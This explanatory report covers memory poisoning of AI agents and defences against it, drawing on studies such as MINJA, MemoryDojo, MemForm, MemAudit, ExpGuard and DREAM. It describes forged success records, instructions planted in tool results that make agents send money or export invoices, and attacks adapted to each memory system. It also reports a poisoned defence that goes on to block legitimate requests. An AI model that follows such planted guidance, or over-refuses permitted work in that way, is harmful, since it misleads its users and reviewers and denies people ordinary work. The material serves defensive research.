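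The researchers suggest that the attack did worse on the last two agents because these could also see search results or product listings that competed with the forged precedent. The health-records agent had only its memory to rely on. A reviewer who sees the evidence beside the precedent may also be harder to mislead, but the experiment didn't involve reviewers and measured only the agents' actions. It also compared forged entries with an empty memory, so it can't show how much more harm false reasons do than honest but outdated ones.

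The reviewer may also see nothing wrong in the finished work. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested poisoned memories relevant to the agent's task. After retrieving such a memory, the agent used it in 60% of evaluations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% with Gemini 3.1. It could do this while still appearing to satisfy the user's request.

A fixed form prevents copied reasons only if every field holds a number or a link, because a free-text field such as "reason" can still contain them.

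### What the form leaves out

A form can contain only true statements and still mislead through what it omits. The simplest example is leaving out failures. AWM, one of the systems Lee and colleagues compared with their own, builds its memory only from successful runs, so every method in it appears to have a perfect record. If a method worked in 9 of 30 attempts and the store kept only the 9, the form would show "9 of 9".

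The form also leaves out the conditions under which the method worked. In the earlier example, the wrong method happened to give the right total in February. Nine months like that would be nine genuine successes, and the method could still fail in June. The *MemForm* benchmark includes such histories, in which the records are authentic but cases that favour the wrong action are over-represented. *MemForm* notes that successes in such a history don't establish that the same action suits the new context.

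An agent can misuse its memories even when nobody has tampered with them. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that agents often behaved unsafely or unreliably because they applied memories from harmless interactions outside the situations where those memories had formed. Sometimes the agent's note was broader than what the user had said, and sometimes the agent overgeneralised from an exact transcript. Filters for malicious content do not catch either error. The reviewer's best protection is to see what the cited cases had in common and how the present request differs from them.

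### How people rate misleading explanations

Before language models, Lakkaraju and colleagues showed that a person could mislead experts with crafted explanations of a conventional black-box model. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports that those explanations followed fixed templates listing the features behind a prediction, so a fixed template does not by itself prevent an explanation from misleading.

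Fan and colleagues ran a larger test with explanations written by a language model. Each of 205 participants saw 40 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. For 10 questions, the answer was correct and the explanation valid. For the other 30, the answer was wrong and the explanation defended it. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on. The first row of the table combines the study's published subgroup averages.

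| Ratings | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.43 | 4.81 |
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |

Overall, participants trusted wrong answers only about 0.4 points less than correct ones. In the roughly 65% of ratings where they relied on the explanation, their trust in the two barely differed. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more. The difference also varied by subject. In business and management, trust averaged 5.07 for wrong answers and 4.56 for correct ones, while in politics and history it averaged 3.71 and 5.00, respectively.

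Fan and colleagues emphasise the near-tie among people who relied on the explanation, but that result is partly due to how the group was selected. Participants who recognised a wrong answer would probably say they had used their own knowledge, so they would be left out of the group. The gap of 0.4 across all ratings is the fairer summary.

The study also had no condition without explanations, so it can't show how much of the trust came from them. Its participants came from a university and an online labour market, and they answered exam questions rather than approving actions. A finance reviewer may know the subject better, but may also be less alert if wrong proposals are much rarer than the study's three in four.

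Participants had little chance to check what they read, because the survey warned them whenever they left the page and the researchers excluded nine people who left it more than five times. The results therefore apply to people who can judge an explanation only by reading it. They are a good reason to give reviewers something to check, but weak evidence about how reviewers judge explanations they can already check.

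### When an approval is stored as a success

Suppose the reviewer accepts "9 of 10" and approves the June figure. If the agent stores the approval as a success, the memory bank will hold ten successes in eleven cases. The June episode closely resembles the July request, so it may displace the one recorded failure from the ten cases the agent retrieves. If it does, July's explanation will read "10 of 10", although the verified record is still 1 of 2.

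The approval adds almost no evidence because the explanation produced it. Suppose that a reviewer who only reads explanations approves 90% of correct figures and 85% of wrong ones (these numbers are invented). An approval then multiplies the odds that the figure is correct by

$$\frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{0.90}{0.85} \approx 1.06.$$

If a comparison with the finance ledger passes 99% of correct figures and 5% of wrong ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a figure is correct by about 20. Recording both events in memory as "success" gives them equal weight.

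*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a similar loop in a hypothetical help desk. While investigating a login problem for a user named Bob, an agent reads the false claim that he is an administrator in a log entry from an outside address. The agent grants Bob administrator rights, which makes the claim true, and records that he has them. In a later session, it trusts Bob's requests more because of that record.

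Systems that draw lessons from episodes can strengthen the effect. In *Memory as Belief* (2026), the prompt for extracting lessons describes the success and failure labels as authoritative and instructs the model to trust successful runs over failed ones when they conflict. This is reasonable if the labels come from a reliable check, but if they come from a reviewer's approvals, the model would discard the run that failed the check against the ledger in favour of runs the reviewer had approved without careful checking.

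The remedy is to store approvals and results in separate fields. The approval field should record who approved the action, what explanation they saw and what they checked. The success field should change only after a person or program tests the result by one of the methods described under score verification. A reviewer who compares the figure with the ledger has tested the result, and the software should store that comparison as evidence.

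### Whether the stated reason drove the choice

An explanation can also be true but unrelated to the decision. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches what led to the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with their own statements, points out that the reasoning models write out before they answer is not guaranteed to be faithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) concerns a further problem, differences between that written reasoning and the answer that follows it. A reviewer who sees only the answer and its justification may therefore miss something mentioned in the reasoning.

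An explanation template avoids some of this uncertainty because ordinary software can fill it from the retrieval log. But the log shows only which records the agent received. In the FARMA study, across 100 ordinary tasks, the health-records agent retrieved past reasoning 98% of the time and used it 63.3% of the time. A template that cites whatever the agent retrieved would therefore sometimes cite records the agent didn't use.

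*Position* describes a faithfulness test in which the tester alters the factors the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the stated reason implies. If the agent says it chose a method because of its record of 9 in 10, the tester can change the record to 1 in 10 in a copy of the memory. If the agent still chooses that method, it had some other reason.

Removing evidence works in a similar way. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes it as the common method for judging explanations of agents that learn by trial and error. The researcher removes whatever the explanation marked as critical and checks that performance falls substantially, then removes what was marked as unimportant and checks that performance barely changes.

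For an agent with a memory, the software can ask for a proposed action several times with different episodes withheld, without carrying any of them out. Invented results for the June request might look like this:

| Episodes withheld | Proposals that use the order date |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 |
| One of the document's eight | 18 of 20 |
| All eight from the document | 4 of 20 |
| The two verified cases | 17 of 20 |

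Withholding one planted episode changes nothing because seven others support the same method, so the software has to withhold all the episodes from one source together. It must also leave their places empty, since top-k retrieval would otherwise fill them with the next closest records, which might come from the same source.

Repetition matters because an agent's output can vary between runs even when nothing has changed, so a single changed proposal could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues re-ran an agent that had no memory on tasks it had solved in at least two of three earlier attempts, and it failed 9.7% of the time.

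In the example, the explanation is faithful because the cited cases did lead the agent to its choice. That makes the situation worse, since the decision depends on eight unverified claims from one document. If the agent had still proposed the order date in 18 of 20 runs with all ten cases withheld, the explanation would have been unfaithful, and the reviewer would need to ask what else had led to the proposal.

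### A form that a reviewer can check

For the June request, a more useful form would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed method | Add up the refunds on orders placed in June |
| Verified results | 1 success and 1 failure, each with a link to the run and to the ledger |
| Unverified results | 8 claimed successes, all from one uploaded document, with no logged runs |
| Reason for the known failure | The total left out refunds on orders from earlier months |
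| Effect of withholding the document | The agent usually proposes a different method |
| Earlier approvals | None |

Every claim in the explanation should link to the logged run behind it. In this example, a reviewer could spot the problem from the links alone, because the agent never carried out the eight tasks in the document and so has no log of them. The links would reveal less about an attack like MINJA, in which the agent actually runs the attacker's requests.

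Lee and colleagues built such links for the agent's own use. Their system, WikiTrace, connects each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. WikiTrace prompts the agent to consult these when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson. In one case, a different memory system had stored a rule that a household task was finished once an object was beside a lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent could not see that run, followed the rule and failed.

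Across eight sets of tasks, an agent given only lessons failed 6.5% of the tasks it could usually solve without memory, compared with 4.5% when it also had access to the source runs. Failures that a language-model judge traced to wrong or misapplied lessons fell from 26 to 13. Access to the sources may not explain all of the improvement, because the agent also did better in runs where it never opened them. The instruction to look for weak lessons may have made it more careful.

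The study didn't involve human reviewers or an attacker. The link to the full run matters more to a reviewer than the link to the summary, because a model writes the summary and may misread the run.

Software should calculate the numbers in the form from logged runs, grouped by independent source, and never copy them from the text of a record. SENTINEL, the defence proposed alongside FARMA, includes a similar check, which compares any claimed number of earlier runs with the number of matching entries in the store.

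That comparison can fail against FARMA, because the number of earlier runs stated in its entries equals the number of forged entries in the store. If the earlier forgeries had got in, the two numbers would match. Counting logged runs instead of stored entries would avoid this, provided the attacker can't write to the log.

SENTINEL also gives the count too little weight. It adds up five warning signs, each worth at most 0.2, and rejects an entry only if the total exceeds 0.5, so a false count alone can't cause a rejection. The full defence reduced FARMA's success rate to 0–6% and rejected none of 326 honest entries, but most of its warning signs depend on wording. In a preliminary test, it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and rephrased the entries. On a reviewer's form, a count that doesn't match the logs should be enough reason to withhold the claim.

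**Failures and sources.** The form should show failures as prominently as successes and give the source of each group of cases. Signed provenance helps verify the source if the signature covers it. If the memory keeps only successes, the form should state that the number of failures is unknown.

In a related proposal, Fan and colleagues suggest that software verify every number and citation in an explanation, label each one as verified or unverifiable, and block or downgrade explanations with claims it can't verify. They also suggest comparing fixed templates with free-form explanations. They tested neither idea. A fixed template would limit persuasive wording but not the figures entered in it, so it could show "9 of 10" as easily as "1 of 2".

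## Tracing and repairing a poisoned memory

Suppose the finance reviewer finds no logged runs behind the document's eight refund cases and suspects poisoning. The owner of the agent then has six things to do, in this order:

1. Stop new writes, because every task the agent finishes may add another copy of the error. The agent can still use the bank for low-risk work, but it shouldn't make payments or change the accounts.
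2. Preserve a copy of the bank, with its scores, sources and embeddings, and the logs of what the agent retrieved and did. The next steps replay past tasks, which requires the memory as it stood at the time.
3. Find the records that influenced the bad action.
4. Find what the agent derived from those records, such as later episodes and lessons.
5. Delete, demote or rewrite the affected records.
6. Rerun the affected tasks and correct any results that other systems have taken from them. If a wrong refund figure stays in the accounts, a later check against the accounts may confirm the same error.

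### Why deleting the first record is not enough

By August, the refund error may have spread well beyond the document:

| Record | How it entered the bank |
|---|---|
| Eight claimed successes | Someone uploaded a document |
| June episode | The agent copied the method from the eight cases |
| July episode | The agent copied it from the eight cases and the June episode |
| Lesson: "Total refunds by order date" | A model distilled it from the June and July episodes |

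If the owner deletes only the eight cases, the August request will still retrieve the June and July episodes and the lesson. These look more trustworthy than the document did, because the agent wrote them itself, based on real runs.

The owner can trace the copies by starting with the set $T_0$ of records known to be bad and repeatedly adding whatever came from a run that retrieved one of them:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n \cup \{m : \text{a run behind } m \text{ retrieved a record in } T_n\}.$$

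The first round adds both episodes and the lesson, because the June and July runs that produced them retrieved the eight cases. The second round would add an August episode that drew only on these three records. The listed records may not all be affected, since agents often retrieve records without using them.

Tracing the poisoning requires a log of what each run retrieved. Without one, the owner may have to restore a copy of the memory bank from before the first planted record, which also discards everything legitimate the agent has learned since.

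### Finding the records behind a bad action

Reading the logs may not reveal which record caused the harm. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* that if changes to two different parts of a memory would produce identical observations, nobody can tell from those observations which change was responsible. To find out, the owner has to alter the memory and run the task again.

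Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, do this one record at a time. Let $h$ be 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. For a request $q$ with the harmful output $y$, the influence of record $m$ is

$$I(m) = h(q, y) - h(q, y_{-m}),$$

where $y_{-m}$ is the agent's output when $m$ is missing from the bank. MemAudit adds up these values over all the harmful outputs under investigation.

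It also looks for records that contradict their neighbours. The anomaly score is

$$C(m) = \sum_{n} w(m, n)\,\mathrm{sim}(m, n),$$

where $n$ runs over the records similar to $m$, and $w$ measures how strongly a small language model thinks the two conflict. MemAudit scales both scores, gives influence a weight of 0.6 and anomaly 0.4, and deletes the highest-ranked records. It deletes nothing until it has scored every harmful event, so no deletion can distort a later replay.

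Tan and colleagues tested this on the question-answering and shopping agents from the MINJA experiments. Planted records made up 20% of the question-answering agent's memory and 15% of the shopping agent's. The table shows attack success before and after the deletions.

| Agent and model | Before | Influence score only | Anomaly score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
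| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of records at random made little difference, so the ranking clearly helps. The 0% attack success rates are less certain because they depend on the weight given to influence. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8, attack success was between 19% and 40% in every row, and an owner would have to choose the weight without knowing which records are planted. The paper's tables also disagree about DeepSeek on questions, with one giving 10% and another 0%. The harm test used the attacker's own target, such as a particular brand of toothbrush. An owner who has seen the bad purchase would know the target, but subtler harm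 is harder to define.

Tan and colleagues warn that MemAudit may delete useful memories, but they report only attack success, so the size of that loss is unknown.

The method broke down once planted records made up about a quarter of the bank. Attack success after the repair was then 40% to 70% for the question-answering agent and 80% to 87% for the shopping agent. Both scores fail for the same reason, which is that the planted records support one another. In the earlier test on the June request, withholding one of the document's eight cases changed nothing, so each has an influence of zero. The anomaly score can even turn against honest records. Suppose four refund records all have a similarity of 0.9, and the honest ones fully contradict the planted ones:

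| Honest records | Planted records | Score of each honest record | Score of each planted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy in such cases. An easier first step is to remove all the records from one source together. In the June test, the document's eight cases had a joint influence of 18/20 − 4/20 = 0.7.

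The paper gives no running times. Most of the computation goes into replaying each harmful event once for every record it retrieved, so 20 bad answers with five retrieved records each take 100 replays. The anomaly score needs only a consumer graphics card.

### Replaying a lesson without its advice

ExpGuard, a system by Chen and colleagues, records where each lesson came from and is meant to act before any harm occurs. It learns from replays which lessons are dangerous for which tasks and repairs a risky lesson when the agent retrieves it.

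Its evidence is a graph with five kinds of node: lessons, tasks, actions, observations, and files or similar objects. Links show which past actions a lesson came from, what each action returned, which action followed, which files an action read or changed, and which tasks and actions the agent has used the lesson for. In the file-cleanup example, the lesson is that cleanup means clearing the workspace. The graph links this lesson to the run it came from and to the new request, which covers only temporary files. The graph includes nothing that happens after the point where the agent would use the lesson.

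To create training data, the software saves a checkpoint just before that moment and runs the task twice from there. The task, files, tools and other lessons are the same in both runs. The first run uses the original lesson. In the second, a model has neutralised it by turning its advice into a description of what happened earlier. For the cleanup task, the pair looks like this (the wording of the lesson is invented):

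| | Original | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | "To clean up, clear the workspace" | "An earlier run treated cleanup as clearing the workspace" |
| Files deleted | Temporary files and project files | Temporary files |
| Attacker's goal reached | Yes | No |
| User's task completed | No | Yes |

The pair gets two labels. The attack label is 1 if the attack succeeds only with the original lesson, and the task-failure label is 1 if the task succeeds only with the neutralised one. Both are 1 here. If the false claim were an honest mistake, there would be no attacker's goal to test for, so the attack label would be "unknown" instead of 0. The task-failure label would still be 1. A useful lesson gets 0 for task failure, because neutralising it doesn't improve the result.

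Unlike a deleted lesson, a neutralised one keeps its place in the top k, so no other record moves in and affects the result.

Chance can still produce a false label, so Chen and colleagues run three pairs and take a majority vote. How well this works depends on how reliable the agent is. Suppose a lesson has no effect and the runs are independent. If the agent fails 10% of the time, one pair gives a false task-failure label in 9% of cases, and the majority vote gives one in about 2%. If the agent fails half the time, the figures are 25% and about 16%.

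A neural network trained on the graphs and labels then estimates both risks without further replays. If the larger estimate reaches a threshold (between 0.076 and 0.093, depending on the benchmark), a language model rewrites the lesson using its history and the current task. The network scores the new version, and the agent receives it only if the risk is now below the threshold. After three failed rewrites, ExpGuard withholds the lesson.

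In one test case, a lesson contained an instruction to export all invoice records to an outside address before reconciling them. ExpGuard removed that instruction and kept the advice on reconciliation. A prompt-injection filter and an auditor running on Claude Opus 5.5 both missed the problem.

When Chen and colleagues allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless lessons, ExpGuard found 69% to 76% of the risky ones, at least 13 percentage points more than any other method. Risky lessons are rare, so many flags are still wrong. In a bank of 1,000 lessons with 100 risky ones, a detector that finds 72% of them would raise 72 correct flags and 90 false ones. Rewriting flagged lessons is therefore much safer than deleting them. The graph's historical links contribute to ExpGuard's accuracy, since shuffling them removed about half of its lead over the next best method.

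The researchers then compared whole defences on three agent benchmarks under three attacks. The first attack overwrites lessons directly, the second plants forged records of success, as MemoryGraft does, and the third plants guidance that takes effect in later tasks. Each figure is an average over the three benchmarks, and task completion is also averaged over the attacks.

| Defence | Success of overwriting | Success of forged successes | Success of delayed guidance | Tasks completed | Added time per task |
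|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 58.1% | 60.6% | 31.5% | 0 s |
| PIGuard, a prompt-injection filter | 21.1% | 46.9% | 53.4% | 44.2% | 0.7 s |
| OWASP Agent Memory Guard | 20.3% | 42.0% | 46.9% | 45.5% | 1.7 s |
| A-MemGuard | 22.2% | 15.5% | 22.2% | 59.6% | 13.2 s |
| Opus 5.5 auditor with rewriting | 19.0% | 27.2% | 34.1% | 57.0% | 24.3 s |
| ExpGuard | 13.1% | 12.7% | 19.5% | 65.6% | 9.7 s |

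ExpGuard and the Opus auditor use the same rewriting step, so ExpGuard's better results come from how it chooses which lessons to rewrite. Against the second and third attacks, it leads A-MemGuard by only two to four percentage points on each benchmark. The researchers also trained ExpGuard on replays from these three benchmarks, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

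ExpGuard acts only when the agent explicitly retrieves a lesson. An agent such as HERMES, which loads its memory at the start of every session, would need a separate check at that point.

### Repair by forgetting

Liu and colleagues leave suspicious records in the bank and reduce their influence. Their method, DREAM, takes its idea from experiments in which a faint reminder weakened people's unwanted memories. Each record has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its similarity to a request. Between tasks, the software adds a little random noise to each embedding $v$ and computes a stability score for the noisy version $\tilde{v}$:

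$$R = \cos(\tilde{v}, v) + p + e^{2(\cos(\tilde{v}, v) - 1)}.$$

The term $p$ is higher when $\tilde{v}$ resembles the original more than it resembles the average embedding in the bank. A record whose score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean becomes suspect, and its suspicion score $s$ rises. A trust score $c$ reflects how often the record has contributed to successful tasks. In each round, a suspect record's weight falls:

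$$w \leftarrow w\,e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0 (1 + ks)(1 - c).$$

With the settings for the health-records agent ($\lambda_0 = 0.4$, $k = 10$), a record with $s = 0.5$ and $c = 0$ has $\lambda = 2.4$, so one round cuts its weight from 1 to 0.09. The weights of stable records with a trust score above 0.5 recover towards 1.

On that agent, with eICU data and GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM reduced the retrieval of AgentPoison's records from 100% to 2% and raised accuracy from 71% to 85%. MINJA's success rate fell from 91% to 2% on the same agent and from 91% to 12% on a question-answering agent, where a language-model auditor reduced it to zero. DREAM also needed the least computation of the defences tested, using 178 seconds and 46,484 tokens for ten requests, compared with about 380 seconds and 74,700 tokens for A-MemGuard.

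It is hard to say why the method works so well. The third term in $R$ is a function of the first, so it adds no new information. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, the first term depends on an embedding's length and not on its direction. If all embeddings have the same length, only $p$ can separate planted records from honest ones. Oddly, each term alone kept the retrieval of planted records below 5% in the ablation, but the first two together let it reach 82%.

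An owner would have trouble choosing the noise level. The best level for the question-answering agent was six times the best level for the health-records agent, and finding it required knowing which records were planted. The cut-off would also flag about a fifth of the records in a memory bank with no planted records if their scores followed a bell curve.

The trust score is meant to protect those honest records, but it also protects a planted record that the agent credits with successes. With $c = 0.9$, the record in the example above would keep a weight of 0.79 after one round. Liu and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew the stability test could design records to pass it, but they consider this difficult in practice. But AgentPoison's attacker already has the embedding model, which is most of what the test uses.

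### What each kind of repair loses

| Repair | What it loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Any useful content, and the evidence unless the owner kept a copy | Another planted record takes the empty place in the top k |
| Demotion | Some use of honest records that the software demotes by mistake | The agent still retrieves the record when nothing else matches well |
| Rewriting | The original wording, unless the software keeps versions | The model leaves the harm in, adds an error or doesn't know the true fact |

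Deleting too many lessons can reduce an agent's task completion more than the poisoning does. When Chen and colleagues set ExpGuard's threshold to zero, it withheld every retrieved lesson. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 11% to 13% of its tasks, compared with 22% to 39% with poisoned lessons and no defence.

The three repairs suit different records in the refund example. The owner can delete the document's eight cases, because no logged run supports them. The June and July episodes describe real runs with wrong results, so it is better to lower their scores, as LUCID does, and keep them as examples of failure. The lesson needs to be rewritten to tell the agent to select refunds by payment date. The rewriting model can make that correction only if it can access the company's refund rule.

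### When a defence learns the wrong rule

Some defences store rules learned from past attacks in a memory of their own. Noor and Jiang (2026) poisoned one such defence, SED (Self-Evolving Defense), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. After each run, a judge model classifies whether the agent did something harmful. If it classifies the run as harmful, another model writes a security rule for later tasks.

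The researchers hid an instruction in material that an agent read on Slack, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged the run harmful. But the rule SED wrote in response was often too broad and treated adding people to channels as unsafe in itself. Before this episode, with the agent running on a Nemotron model, SED allowed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people (five tasks, ten times each). Afterward, only 18 of 50 succeeded. Unrelated tasks still worked, and SED still blocked all 60 attempts at the original injection.

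This agrees with the MEMBRANE result, where false labels made a guard refuse harmless requests but let almost no extra attacks through. Five more direct attempts to corrupt SED, such as forging evidence for the judge, all failed, although some tests had only a few cases.

Tracing is harder here because the error is in the scope of the rule, and nothing in the chain is false. The attack happened and the judge was right about it, so a search for false records would find nothing. The same thing can happen without an attacker, because the judge sometimes marked legitimate work, such as adding an internal colleague, as harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

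The attack works only if the agent obeys the first injection. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each ignored it in all 16 attempts, so SED had nothing to learn from.

Deleting the rule would let staff work again but would also remove the protection, so Noor and Jiang tried two ways of narrowing the rule before SED stored it. The first shows the rule-writing model a similar, legitimate request alongside the attack. The second generates eight legitimate requests, checks whether the rule would block them or fails to consider who made the request, and has the model rewrite the rule if it is too broad. The table gives the share of legitimate requests that succeeded in a separate set of runs. For gpt-oss-120b, it covers only the two tasks that the model could do reliably.

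| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no fix | 52% | 44% |
| Legitimate example beside the attack | 82% | 72% |
| Test for breadth, then rewrite | 88% | 60% |

Both fixes helped without letting the injection through, and neither was clearly better than the other. Even when the rule correctly exempted requests from authorised users, the agent sometimes applied it too cautiously and still refused them. An owner who repairs a rule therefore has to rerun the blocked requests as well as read the new wording.

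## Testing whether a defence works

Rerunning blocked requests tests one repaired rule. To test a whole defence, the owner has to attack a copy of the agent and compare the results with those of an undefended copy. A fair test meets five conditions:

- The test attacker has only the access a real one could get, such as an ordinary account or the ability to send an email. Writing records straight into the database skips the storage policy.
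- The memory bank already holds many honest records, including some on the targeted subject. In the re-test of MINJA, six of them were enough to stop most attacks.
- The test runs over several sessions. Dash and colleagues point out that benchmarks for prompt injection measure the effect of an instruction in the session where it appears, so they miss one that the agent stores and follows later.
- The attacker knows the defence and can revise the attack.
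- The owner measures both the harm under attack and the usefulness lost when there is no attack.

Good performance on ordinary tasks does not show that an agent is safe from memory poisoning. In the *MemPoison* benchmark, the ten models completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories, but gave the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of poisoned cases.

### Following one planted instruction

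*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows a single poisoned observation through an agent's later work. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The agent does each task in a new session but keeps its memory. The attacker intervenes only once, during the first task, by placing an instruction in the result of a tool call, for example to send $10 to a certain account.

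The researchers compared five memory systems, mainly with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The table covers the 93 trajectories that stay within one domain.

| Memory system | Instruction stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Followed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
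| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent followed what it retrieved. For Graphiti, that is 33.4% × 23.2% = 7.8%. We don't multiply by the storage rate as well, because the retrieval rate already includes runs in which the agent stored nothing.

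Graphiti and Mem0 look equally safe if judged by that product alone, but they have different weaknesses. Mem0 failed to store the instruction in two runs out of five. Graphiti almost always stored it, but its search returns short facts extracted from past sessions, and these often left the instruction out. If a Graphiti owner changed the search to return whole sessions, the agent could start retrieving poison that was already stored.

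*MemoryDojo* calls the last two columns *reach*. Runs had 7.6 later tasks on average. With Letta, the attack affected one run in six, but about seven tasks in each affected run. With A-Mem, it affected almost half of the runs, and between three and four tasks in each affected run. The share of runs matters more when a single payment would do serious damage, and the share of tasks matters more when small errors add up.

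The researchers also distinguished two ways the instruction came back. In *persistence*, the agent retrieves an entry from the poisoned session itself. In *propagation*, it retrieves a later entry that has picked up the instruction, for instance because the agent followed the instruction and stored the result. In the refund example, retrieving the document's eight cases is persistence, and retrieving the June and July episodes is propagation. With A-Mem, among the tasks where the agent retrieved poisoned entries, 60% involved only original entries, 8% only later ones and 32% both.

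### Adapting the attack to the memory

In a second round, a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rewrote the instruction for each memory system. The model had a description of the system and feedback from practice tasks in a separate environment.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, original | Later tasks affected, adapted | Gain in percentage points | Success in the first session, original → adapted |
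|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 21.0% | 44.0% | 23.0 | 25.3% → 19.4% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.6 | 23.1% → 4.3% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 31.0 | 24.2% → 25.8% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 13.1 | 21.0% → 9.7% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 9.4 | 23.1% → 24.7% |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as an increase of about 2% to 31%, which is in percentage points. In relative terms, the rate rose by a fifth for Graphiti and tripled for Letta.

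On Mem0, the adapted attack succeeded less than half as often in the first session but affected more than twice as many later tasks, so a single-session test would have been misleading.

The gains came from different stages. Letta's agent followed 64% of the poison it retrieved, up from 24%, while Mem0 stored the instruction more often as well. The poison also spread more to later entries. Depending on the system, 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved poison now retrieved at least one of these later entries, so deleting only the original entries just before those tasks would have left some of the poison in place.

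*MemoryDojo* tests no added defences, so its attacker adapted only to the memory. A test of a defence should give the attacker the same kind of feedback from a defended agent.

### Starting with a full memory

Most of these runs began with an empty memory. For 31 trajectories that mix the four domains, the researchers also filled the memory beforehand with an average of 48 ordinary conversations.

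| Memory system | Later tasks affected, empty at the start | Later tasks affected, filled at the start | Runs affected, filled at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Letta went from the most affected system to the least. Although Memora's figure was only 5.3%, the attack worked at least once in 45% of its runs.

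The attack never succeeded against Letta in 124 runs. When an attack has no successes in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about $3/n$, or 2.4% here. The uncertainty is larger than this because the runs reuse the same 31 trajectories. The added conversations were also general rather than records of the targeted tasks, so the owner should test with a copy of the real memory bank.

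### Poisoning what the agent learns from

*MemoryDojo* plants instructions, but an agent that learns from episodes can also go wrong because its records of what worked are false or one-sided. *MemForm* tests this with 1,016 pairs of cases. In each pair, the agent faces the same decision twice, once with a memory formed from clean material and once with one formed from manipulated material.

In one scenario, a support agent has to decide whether to merge two tickets that have different order numbers and no confirmed account in common. The correct policy is to keep them separate. An attacker could change the agent's memory in five ways:

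| Type | What the attacker changes | Are the recorded outcomes false? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The finished lesson, which now favours merging | There need not be any |
| Evidence | Three of the four records, replaced with invented successful merges | Yes |
| Scope | The situations covered, so that true successes seem to apply more widely | No |
| Selection | Which four records the agent keeps from a pool of about nine | No |
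| Order | The sequence of the same six records, so that those favouring merging come last | No |

Evidence poisoning directly tests a defence against false performance records. Content poisoning is also relevant if the attacker can write a lesson or a score into the bank. Scope, selection and order attacks leave every recorded outcome true, so even a perfect check of each score would miss them.

The next table shows how often attacks succeeded on multiple-choice decisions. It covers the least and most affected of six models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without A-MemGuard, the defence that compares what retrieved records imply.

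| Type | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | DeepSeek | DeepSeek with A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 20.4% | 90.6% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Evidence | 19.1% | 78.5% | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| Scope | 46.9% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 66.1% |
| Selection | 52.4% | 84.3% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| Order | 37.1% | 95.1% | 56.8% | 21.4% |

A-MemGuard lowered the average by 8.2 percentage points, the most of the five defences tested. But about 7 of those points came from order poisoning, and A-MemGuard did almost nothing against invented successes. An owner who looked only at the average would overestimate its protection against invented successes.

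Selection poisoning was largely reversible. When DeepSeek formed its memory from the whole pool instead of the attacker's four records, it made the correct decision 96% of the time, up from 29%. A storage rule that discards failures could therefore cause some of the same harm as the attack.

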